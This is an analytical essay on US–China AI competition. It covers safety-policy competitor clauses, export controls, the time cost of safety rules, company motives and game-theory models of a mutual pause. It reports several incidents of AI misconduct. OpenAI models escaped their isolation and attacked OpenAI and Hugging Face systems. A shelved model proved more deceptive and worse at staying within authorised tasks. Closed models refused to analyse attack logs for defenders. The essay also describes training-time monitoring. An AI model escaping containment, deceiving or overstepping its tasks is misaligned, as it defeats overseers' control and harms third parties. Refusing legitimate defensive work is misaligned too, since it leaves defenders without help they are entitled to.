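Publishing a safety procedure does not delay a model. Complying with many state laws takes money and lawyers' time, which is a fair argument for a single national standard. But it is hard to see how it would shorten a large developer's lead over China by even a week. The ten-year ban would have stopped states from enforcing transparency laws along with much stricter ones. Its supporters were therefore citing competition with China to oppose some rules that have almost no effect on it.

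In July 2026, the month Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, David Sacks, who had become Trump's AI adviser in 2025, called for avoiding "unnecessary rules". His call can't be assessed without knowing which rules are unnecessary and how long they would delay a model.

In September, Speaker Johnson rejected a more specific measure, a moratorium on AI development, and no moratorium followed. But Amodei, whose essay had started the exchange, had also rejected a full pause, so Johnson did not defeat anything Amodei was asking for. Treasury Secretary Bessent took a middle position. Qi cites a Reuters report that Bessent wanted AI laboratories held accountable for their creations but thought it important to stay ahead of China.

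China was a stated reason in all these cases, but that does not prove it changed the outcome. Companies and legislators have other motives for opposing regulation, including financial ones. The Senate vote also suggests that the argument has limits, because few senators doubted that China was a serious competitor, yet almost all voted to let states keep their laws.

### Competitor clauses

Companies have written similar reasoning into their safety policies through competitor clauses, which let them relax a safeguard if a rival releases a dangerous model without one. OpenAI's clause is the clearest example.

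OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing such a model. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development as well.

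If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in that area, under conditions it has set itself. It must rigorously confirm the other release and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

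The last condition is easy to meet when the other model is open-weight. Users can remove any safeguards it has, so almost any filter on OpenAI's own service would be more protective. The public would then depend mostly on OpenAI's judgment about the overall risk. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides, but the board can reverse the decision.

Competitors' behaviour can also influence OpenAI without the clause. When the same group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI promises to publicly announce only formal adjustments, so outsiders might never learn that a rival's carelessness had changed the outcome of an ordinary decision.

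Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of other developers from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

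Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, promises three things that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
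- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own models until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation the competition argument describes. In such a race, Anthropic would be free to continue or to stop. Anthropic (2026) made the freedom to stop clearer in an April revision, and the company says it would strongly consider stopping.

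A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably accelerated progress dramatically, roughly doubling its pace. Anthropic recently declared that it had seen such an acceleration, but its promise to delay when it is the leader probably does not apply, because OpenAI is usually only a few months away. The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November therefore seems to have been voluntary.

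Google DeepMind's clause is the vaguest. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised, the company warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". It set no test for deciding when others had fallen short and did not promise to announce a change.

### The reasoning and the ratchet

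In its defence, Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It says that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

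This argument depends on how much a careful company loses by pausing. A company that fell years behind might well lose its influence over the industry, but one that fell six weeks behind could keep studying models almost as good as the best. A pause by a leading developer would also slow down any rival that copies its models.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gives the rewrite a mixed review in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. It values the new public risk reports, though they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. But it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

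OpenAI's clause drew similar criticism when it appeared in April 2025, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival (Fortune, 2025). The critics fear that companies will loosen their safeguards in response to one another and never tighten them again.

A clause that limits each company to a small increase in risk does not prevent a large combined increase. Suppose an unprotected model creates 100 units of risk, and five companies each add four units by loosening their safeguards. Each raises the total by no more than 4 percent, but together they raise it by 20 percent, and a sixth company would start from a baseline of 120. OpenAI's clause also contains no promise to restore a safeguard if the rival later improves.

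Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's mentions China. A law that bound every American developer would make the clauses largely unnecessary at home, but it could not be enforced against a Chinese developer that published a dangerous model.

OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause so far, although it arguably could have. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, which was freely available by September 2026, had weak safeguards and could build working browser attacks cheaply, which looks close to OpenAI's description of a High capability in hacking. Yet OpenAI tightened its own safeguards that summer.

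Anthropic gave up a firm promise because it feared a race in which careless developers set the pace, yet it wrote in its July policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". This is the best evidence that competition weakens safeguards, because the company gave competition as its reason for dropping the promise. Three months after rewriting the policy, Anthropic itself warned in *2028* that a close race with China could weaken safeguards.

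The change affected Anthropic's security commitments. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect the parameters of models that can automate AI research against thieves backed by the most powerful states, which it expects to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself promises only to fund ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse detailed logs of its AI development, and publish reports on the results. It therefore does not promise to provide the recommended protection against theft on its own, although that protection would help to preserve the American lead.

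### When security worries made the rules stricter

A shrinking lead does not always make governments want fewer rules. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) reported on 22 July that new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the American lead from months to weeks. (Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post.) Chow listed how tightly to control access to American frontier models among the questions facing Washington. The joint British and American test published soon afterwards found Kimi K3 well behind in hacking, so a government that had loosened a rule because of the reported lead would have relied on a doubtful figure.

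Washington had already begun to tighten control. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly does not require a licence. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step but wants Congress to require outside testing for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

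On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, the same kind of law that restricts chip sales, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains, described the measure as a brief restriction on foreign access to Fable and Mythos, designed to keep infrastructure safe (The Star, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

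An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice. If so, an administration that had promised to remove obstacles to AI did more to hold back finished models than any state transparency law. But strict control can still be a poor safety rule. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Without published criteria, developers cannot know which safeguards would satisfy the government, and the public cannot tell whether officials are treating companies equally. For this reason, Amodei's proposal includes protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

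OpenAI tightened its practices after its models broke out of the systems meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI says that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face and asks governments to impose safety and security requirements on developers like itself.

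OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A misjudgment like that can happen without any pressure from China, so critics should not blame competition for every missing safeguard.

A second warning came from Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. The company paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model, able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems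 and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but was still rewriting it in August. The measures it announced were stricter, although a company that rewrites its rules just as they begin to bind could easily weaken them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from trial and error.

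On the same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

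Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert whom Qi interviewed in September, had predicted that "no company will actually slow down". He was wrong about OpenAI, at least for a few weeks, though the company did feel the pressure he described. *People must remain in control of the future*, its November proposal for shared limits, acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said that pausing training and evaluation had hurt its competitive position. Because it paused after an embarrassing breach, its decision is weaker evidence of what it would do in a year without one.

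### What a safety rule costs in time

People who cite China as a reason to oppose "regulation" rarely say which kind they mean, although different kinds affect the lead over China very differently. Release rules hold finished models back from customers, while rules on training or research can delay the next model. Security rules protect models at any stage from theft and misuse by insiders.

The 30-day access period in the June order applies to a model's release. If government testers work while the company finishes its own checks, the release may not be delayed. If they start only when the model is ready, the release comes a month later. The delay does not grow with each model. A company that would have released models in January, May and September would instead release them in February, June and October, and its lead in released models would stay one month shorter.

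A one-month review before release would shorten the American lead by less than a month. Even a full month would be between an eighth and a quarter of the lead, since Chinese models trail American ones by four to eight months. Development need not slow down, because the developer can use the model internally during the review and keep training its successor. Chinese developers who want to copy the model must also wait for its release. If half of their progress depends on such copying, the review shortens the lead by half a month. The government also gets an early look at a system that could matter for defence. Chinese developers face a similar delay, because they must pass a security assessment before they deploy a product to the public.

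Training rules deserve more attention from anyone worried about China. OpenAI's pause lasted about two weeks and could have delayed it by no more than that. Its new monitoring has a lasting effect, because it adds about 20 percent to the compute needed. Programs check every token that a model produces or reads during training and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

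That overhead can be converted into time with the same rough method as a compute ratio. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that needs 1.2 times as much compute for the same result falls behind by

12 × log(1.2) ÷ log(4) ≈ 1.6 months.

If training methods also keep improving at their usual rate, the delay is about 0.9 months. It stays the same over time as long as monitoring takes a constant share of compute. These figures are too high for OpenAI as a whole because the requirement covers only reinforcement learning on its most capable models and Astra's use of tools.

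| Measure | What it delays | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| State transparency laws | Nothing directly | Staff time and legal fees |
| Government access 30 days before release | Release | 0 to 1 month |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's two models | Use by customers | 19 days |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Less than 2 months until GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | Training | About 2 weeks |
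| OpenAI's monitoring | Training and some internal use | Up to 0.9 to 1.6 months |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model in research | Research | 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI can do nearly all office work |
| Protecting parameters from theft | Some research work | Unknown, but it also protects the lead |

The waiting period, for which the table gives AI Futures Project's estimate, is the only measure that could use up a four-month lead by itself. Competition with China is a serious argument against that rule, but the argument depends on whether slowing down would be worth the lost lead. It is a weak argument against a 30-day review and almost irrelevant to a transparency law.

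Security rules are the easiest to defend on competitive grounds. Tighter access to a model's parameters may annoy researchers and slow some of their work, but a single theft of those parameters could erase the whole lead. Amodei's proposed law would require strong security standards and regular attempts to break through them. A politician who mainly wants to stay ahead of China should support this part even while opposing the rest.

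Opponents can fairly reply that delays add up and that a review may not end on time. The pause and the monitoring together could delay OpenAI's development by up to two months, and its customers would then wait another month for release. If a government can block a model, the delay has no fixed limit, because it lasts until the developer fixes the problem or persuades officials that there isn't one. The rule is meant to hold back dangerous models, but how long it delays a safe one depends on how quickly and competently the government can test it. A well-staffed CAISI with published criteria would therefore do more to protect the American lead than abolishing the review would.

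## Whose interests does the argument serve?

Every major party to the debate about China has a stake in its own position. Anthropic gains if Chinese competitors lack chips, Nvidia gains if it can sell them more chips, other American developers gain from lighter rules and public support, and each government gains from blaming the other. These interests are a good reason to discount the parties' unsupported claims, but not to reject claims that outsiders can check. Anthropic has acted against its short-term interest at least twice, though the cost of only one of those actions is known, and Anthropic could easily afford it.

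### What each party stands to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so cheap Chinese models compete with it for customers. Chip controls weaken those competitors and leave more chips for American buyers while factories cannot meet demand. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, which gives it an unusually large stake in the supply of chips. Its prospectus also lists distillation as a business risk. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors such copying could let competitors launch products at lower cost.

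Critics also accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to favour the companies it should restrain. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, among others, thinks safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. If every developer had to run a testing programme costing $50 million a year, a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue would spend half of that revenue on testing. Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, could cover the cost with about seven hours of revenue.

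Anthropic's proposals would mostly avoid this problem, because Amodei wants to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. A small company would face the tests only once it approached the frontier, and by then it would be spending far more on chips. The charge is more serious for developers of powerful open-weight models, because a test might show that a model is too dangerous to publish. The company then could not sell it as planned, however much it spent on compliance.

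Karpf (2026) makes a broader charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic", partly because they would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. He believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that the company was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. In his view, Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic (2026) had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, more than three months before Amodei called for pacing, and it published the full version on 26 October.

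The timing is suspicious but hard to interpret, because self-interest could explain almost anything Anthropic did. Karpf thinks the company was winning the race, so a slowdown would have protected its position. Mowshowitz thinks it was struggling against OpenAI that summer, in which case a slowdown would have given it time to catch up. Calling for slower progress could also put off investors who are paying for growth.

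Anthropic's statements to those investors are more informative, since a company can be sued over a misleading prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic would not pace its development alone, apart from accepting embedded evaluators. The prospectus expresses much less alarm than the September essay. Yet five weeks later Anthropic delayed its next training run on its own, which was more than investors had reason to expect.

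If Anthropic later puts growth ahead of caution, its founders will not be able to blame other shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against a stated public purpose.

Nvidia currently earns little of its revenue from China. In the quarter to October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion total revenue. Its $130 billion forecast for the following quarter assumes no sales of data-centre chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The future Chinese market is worth more to Nvidia. If Jensen Huang's $50 billion figure for that market is yearly, it equals about 11 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue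 at the October quarter's rate.

Other American developers gain from lighter rules, and some have spent money on political influence. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. The gift does not seem to have bought OpenAI an exemption, since a few months later the government asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

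The gains for governments are political and cannot be measured in money. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown by telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar, a technology news site. Because he cited China, he did not have to explain what was wrong with any particular safety rule. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, answered Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", but did not mention the weak safeguards on Chinese models.

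### The letter on open-weight models

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that 25 companies published an open letter on 24 July opposing early limits on open-weight models. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories.

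*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published, warns against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The companies argue that open-weight models are cheaper, give customers more control and let many researchers look for flaws. They admit that a model can't be withdrawn once it is published, but they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also ask for public support, including more compute for start-ups and researchers.

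The letter never mentions China, although Chinese models had prompted the dispute. McGuire told CFR that nobody in Washington was then pushing to ban open-weight models in general, and that the discussion was about Chinese ones. A company that runs a Chinese model to save money could therefore defend its supplier by arguing for American openness.

| Company | Open letter | Relevant business |
|---|---|---|
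| Nvidia | Among the first 25 | Sells chips to run both open and closed models |
| Microsoft | Among the first 25 | Rents out computing power and sells software that uses AI |
| Meta | Among the first 25 | Has published its own open-weight models |
| Replit | Signed | Builds its programming service on other companies' models |
| DoorDash | Signed by 3 August | Uses many Chinese models |
| Google and OpenAI | Joined within days | Sell mostly closed models |
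| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells closed models |

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position. This fits Nvidia, because every additional model creates demand for chips, and Replit, whose head of AI told Forlini that Chinese models would put welcome pressure on prices. But it does not explain why Google and OpenAI signed. Free models could force both to lower their prices, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. Forlini attributes OpenAI's decision to fear that the government would decide which models companies may offer.

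Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He opposed banning open-weight models and wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or the Chinese state. He asked instead for chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

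He rejected a ban that would probably have benefited Anthropic, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic supports whatever hurts its Chinese competitors. But he wrote the post after critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, when supporting one would have isolated the company further. The measures he did request would also weaken Chinese competitors.

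### What a motive can and cannot show

A statement is useful evidence only if the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. In terms of probability,

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance the party makes the claim if it is true) ÷ (chance the party makes the claim if it is false).

Suppose a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true. A disinterested expert would make it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing the expert make the claim raises its probability to 82 percent. A company that profits from the claim might make it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing the company make the claim raises its probability from 50 percent to only 53 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that a motive can make testimony nearly worthless without making the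 claim less likely. The same reasoning explains why admissions against interest, such as DeepSeek's statements that it lacks compute, are so useful.

In his July post, Amodei claimed that China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips" because China makes few chips and models improve predictably with more compute. The first reason does not depend on Anthropic's word, because Epoch AI and McGuire, using different methods, both put Huawei's output in 2026 at about 4 percent of Nvidia's.

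The second reason holds only if Chinese researchers do not have much better training methods. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, making up a 25-fold shortfall would take methods about

8 × log₂(25) ≈ 37 months

ahead of American ones. China could reduce this by giving all its chips to one developer. If the leading American developer had only a quarter of the American total, the shortfall would be about sixfold, and China would need a lead of 21 months in methods. Nothing suggests that it has one.

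Amodei's claim is well supported for the next few years, but "cannot" is too strong for 2030. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict enforcement and rapid growth in Chinese chipmaking, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls to 5. If China then put all its chips into one project and the leading American developer still had a quarter of the American total, that developer would have only 1.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project. Less than three months of improvement in methods would close that gap.

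Nvidia's best-known claim, that selling chips keeps China dependent, is weak for now because Huawei already sells all it can make. Nvidia has better evidence for its claim about open models and security. When it launched an industry alliance for open models three days after the letter, it argued that defenders are constrained if they cannot run advanced AI on their own systems. Hugging Face, a hosting company, had just needed to do this after OpenAI's models attacked it. Axios reports that closed commercial models refused, for security reasons, to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself.

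Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, which gives Nvidia a direct interest in open models, but this does not change what happened with the logs. The case shows that open models can help defenders in an emergency, but not that they help defenders more than attackers overall, because GLM-5.3, for example, also builds working attacks cheaply. Closed models could also have helped if their developers had given trusted defenders a version that refused fewer requests, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

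Amodei expects attackers to have the advantage, particularly in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He proposes testing models before release to find out whether they can give such help, which would settle the dispute more fairly than relying on either company's word.

### Positions that cost money

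Anthropic's terms already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies kept using its models through foreign subsidiaries. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) banned any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other unsupported regions. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the ban the first of its kind by an American AI company and cited an executive who put the impact on revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) later put the impact at "several hundred million dollars".

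Around the time of the ban, Anthropic said its revenue had reached an annual rate of $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months earlier. If the ban cost $200 million to $500 million a year, Anthropic gave up about 3 to 7 percent of its revenue, or less than a month of growth. But revenue has grown almost tenfold since then. If sales to the banned customers would have grown as fast, the ban now costs $2 billion to $5 billion a year.

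The ban also had commercial benefits. One of Anthropic's stated reasons for it was the risk that Chinese-owned customers would distil its models and compete with American companies. If the ban made copying harder, giving up those customers' revenue also helped protect the rest of Anthropic's revenue. The ban is therefore good evidence that Anthropic takes Chinese competition seriously, but weaker evidence that it puts national security above profit.

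Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War is harder to explain by self-interest. In February 2026, the department insisted on the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, though in the same statement he supported using AI to defeat "our autocratic adversaries". Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

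The dispute may have won Anthropic some admirers, but the company warned investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports a similar warning about the company's views on safety. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so the court case is better evidence of harm to the company than the warnings.

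Anthropic refused the department's terms and kept two limits, at the risk of losing a customer. In the same month, it dropped its central safety promise. Keeping that promise might have meant losing its place at the frontier. Amodei has supported chip controls more consistently, but this proves less because the controls have suited Anthropic's business throughout.

Nvidia's consistency has the same weakness, because Huang has long opposed strict controls but his company has always had chips to sell to China. Nvidia halted licensed H200 shipments in November, which could have been a costly concession, but the company did not explain why it did so.

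OpenAI is harder to classify. The company and its senior staff were asking Washington for quite different things in the same week. On 22 July, Axios reported that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and within days it signed the letter defending them. A spokesperson had said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness", so signing the letter was more a change of emphasis than a reversal. Willison (2026) records in *Open letters about AI development* that on 28 July OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement calling for tools to slow AI development.

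Both governments have been less consistent. Washington reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip within three months in 2025, and Beijing rejected the same chip despite condemning American chip controls.

### Who should set the pace?

Karpf argues that the government should regulate the industry, because self-regulation will serve those who run it. He doubts that embedded evaluators can be independent. If Anthropic or its funders pay them as much as Anthropic's own staff, they will share the company's interests, and if they earn much less, many will eventually want to work there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company before it collapsed in a fraud scandal.

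He is less convincing when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in July, and in November he proposed a law that would let the government stop a training run. Congress could adopt that proposal without letting Anthropic choose the thresholds or the evaluators. But government control would not remove the conflict of interest, because the Commerce Department, which tests models and licenses chip sales, also promotes American technology.

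How far behind Chinese developers are and how many chips they have are factual questions for analysts. But how much of the lead to give up for a lower risk of disaster is a political choice, and an AI company's expertise gives it no special right to make that choice. Elected legislators also have donors and rivals to consider, but voters can remove them.

Some of the facts come from sources with less at stake, such as the British and American test of Kimi K3, which contradicted Moonshot's claim to match the best American models. Britain is an American ally, but it does not depend on Nvidia's sales or Anthropic's share price. Anyone with enough chips can also download the Chinese models and repeat the tests. Closed American models are harder to check because outsiders can use them only on the developer's terms. Company filings also help. Nvidia's forecast of no data-centre sales to China is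 a better guide to its immediate expectations than Huang's speeches about the market.

The hardest evidence to obtain is on how much AI is speeding up research inside American companies. Amodei's case for slowing down now depends heavily on it, and the developers hold nearly all the data. Embedded evaluators could check the figures, but they would be more credible if a public agency chose and paid them and received their reports directly.

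## Could the United States and China agree to slow down together?

A verified agreement would remove the main objection to slowing down, because neither country would lose ground to the other. The two governments are far from such an agreement. In 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither promised to slow its developers. Inspectors also could not yet check such a promise without very intrusive access to data centres.

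If Chinese developers slowed down as much as American ones, the American lead would stay the same and both countries would gain time for safety work. The slowdown could then last much longer than the four to eight months that today's lead allows. Qi reports that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

### What each country stands to gain

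Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats the choice as a game between two countries that can each pause or race. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that each country cares about surviving and about controlling the technology. Its payoff is

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × (value of survival + share of control × value of control) − cost.

In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 and full control is worth another 4. Two countries that make the same choice share control equally, while a country that races alone gets all of it. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's expected payoff is (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5.

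The table shows one country's payoffs in Gan's example and in two variations. In the first variation, the risk rises to 40 percent if one country races and 50 percent if both do. In the second, the risks are the same as in Gan's example, but control is worth only 1.

| Outcome | Gan's example | Racing is more dangerous | Control is worth less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.15 |
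| This country races, the other slows down | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| This country slows down, the other races | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In Gan's example, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and each get a payoff of 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a mutual pause. In this case, governments fear losing the race more than they fear an accident, and only inspections can sustain an agreement.

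With Gan's other values unchanged, a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that has slowed down if racing alone carries a risk above 34 percent. Each country would still race if it expected the other to, so the main task would be to assure each that the other will slow down. If a country values control no more than survival, slowing down is better for it whatever the rival does.

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, so nobody can say which column describes the two governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would make it less tempted to race than Gan's example assumes. The paper also adds the danger of war, which the table leaves out and which would make racing look worse. Governments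 can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, so each might overestimate its own strength, and fear of a sudden shift in power could make both quicker to attack in a crisis.

### How long a pause could last

Inspectors could deter cheating without catching every attempt. In Gan's example, a country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes the race. A 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating no better than keeping the agreement. But 68 percent of attempts would still succeed at that detection rate, so a government that considers successful cheating by its rival intolerable would need much stricter monitoring.

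Monitoring also becomes harder as a pause continues. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme would progress faster the later it started. Gan assumes that China starts six months behind and learns much of what it knows from American developers. If China cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to close that gap, because it would have less to learn from American developers once they had paused. If it started cheating after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

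In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating starts to cost more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a long pause would require limits on new chips or steadily cheaper inspections.

Gan also simulates the risk of catastrophe, which is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27 percent if both do. An agreement to pause for a year therefore adds little safety compared with the leader pausing alone. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, and a two-year mutual pause lowers the risk to 7 percent.

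That result assumes the first country to finish can somehow end the danger from the other's programme. If it can't, the risk after two years is 79 percent, because the Chinese programme still has to pass through the most dangerous stage with less safety knowledge. A deal would therefore have to cover safety research as well as the pause.

### Two views of export controls in a deal

Anthropic thinks talks with China would go best if the United States had a large lead. IFP agrees that a lead provides leverage, and estimates that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise America's compute advantage from about 10 times to well over 100 times. It thinks these controls, combined with action against distillation and theft, could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. IFP's compute estimate is very optimistic compared with Rhodium Group's scenarios, in which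 the advantage never exceeds 17 times.

A lead in compute would also give Washington more time to respond to cheating. Gan calculates that if China had as much compute as the United States but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring cheating would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

In October 2026, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to use the threat of throttling Chinese AI to obtain a deal in which both countries slow down. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that Washington would give up the throttling in return. Amodei, by contrast, wants Washington to keep the controls while it seeks coordination.

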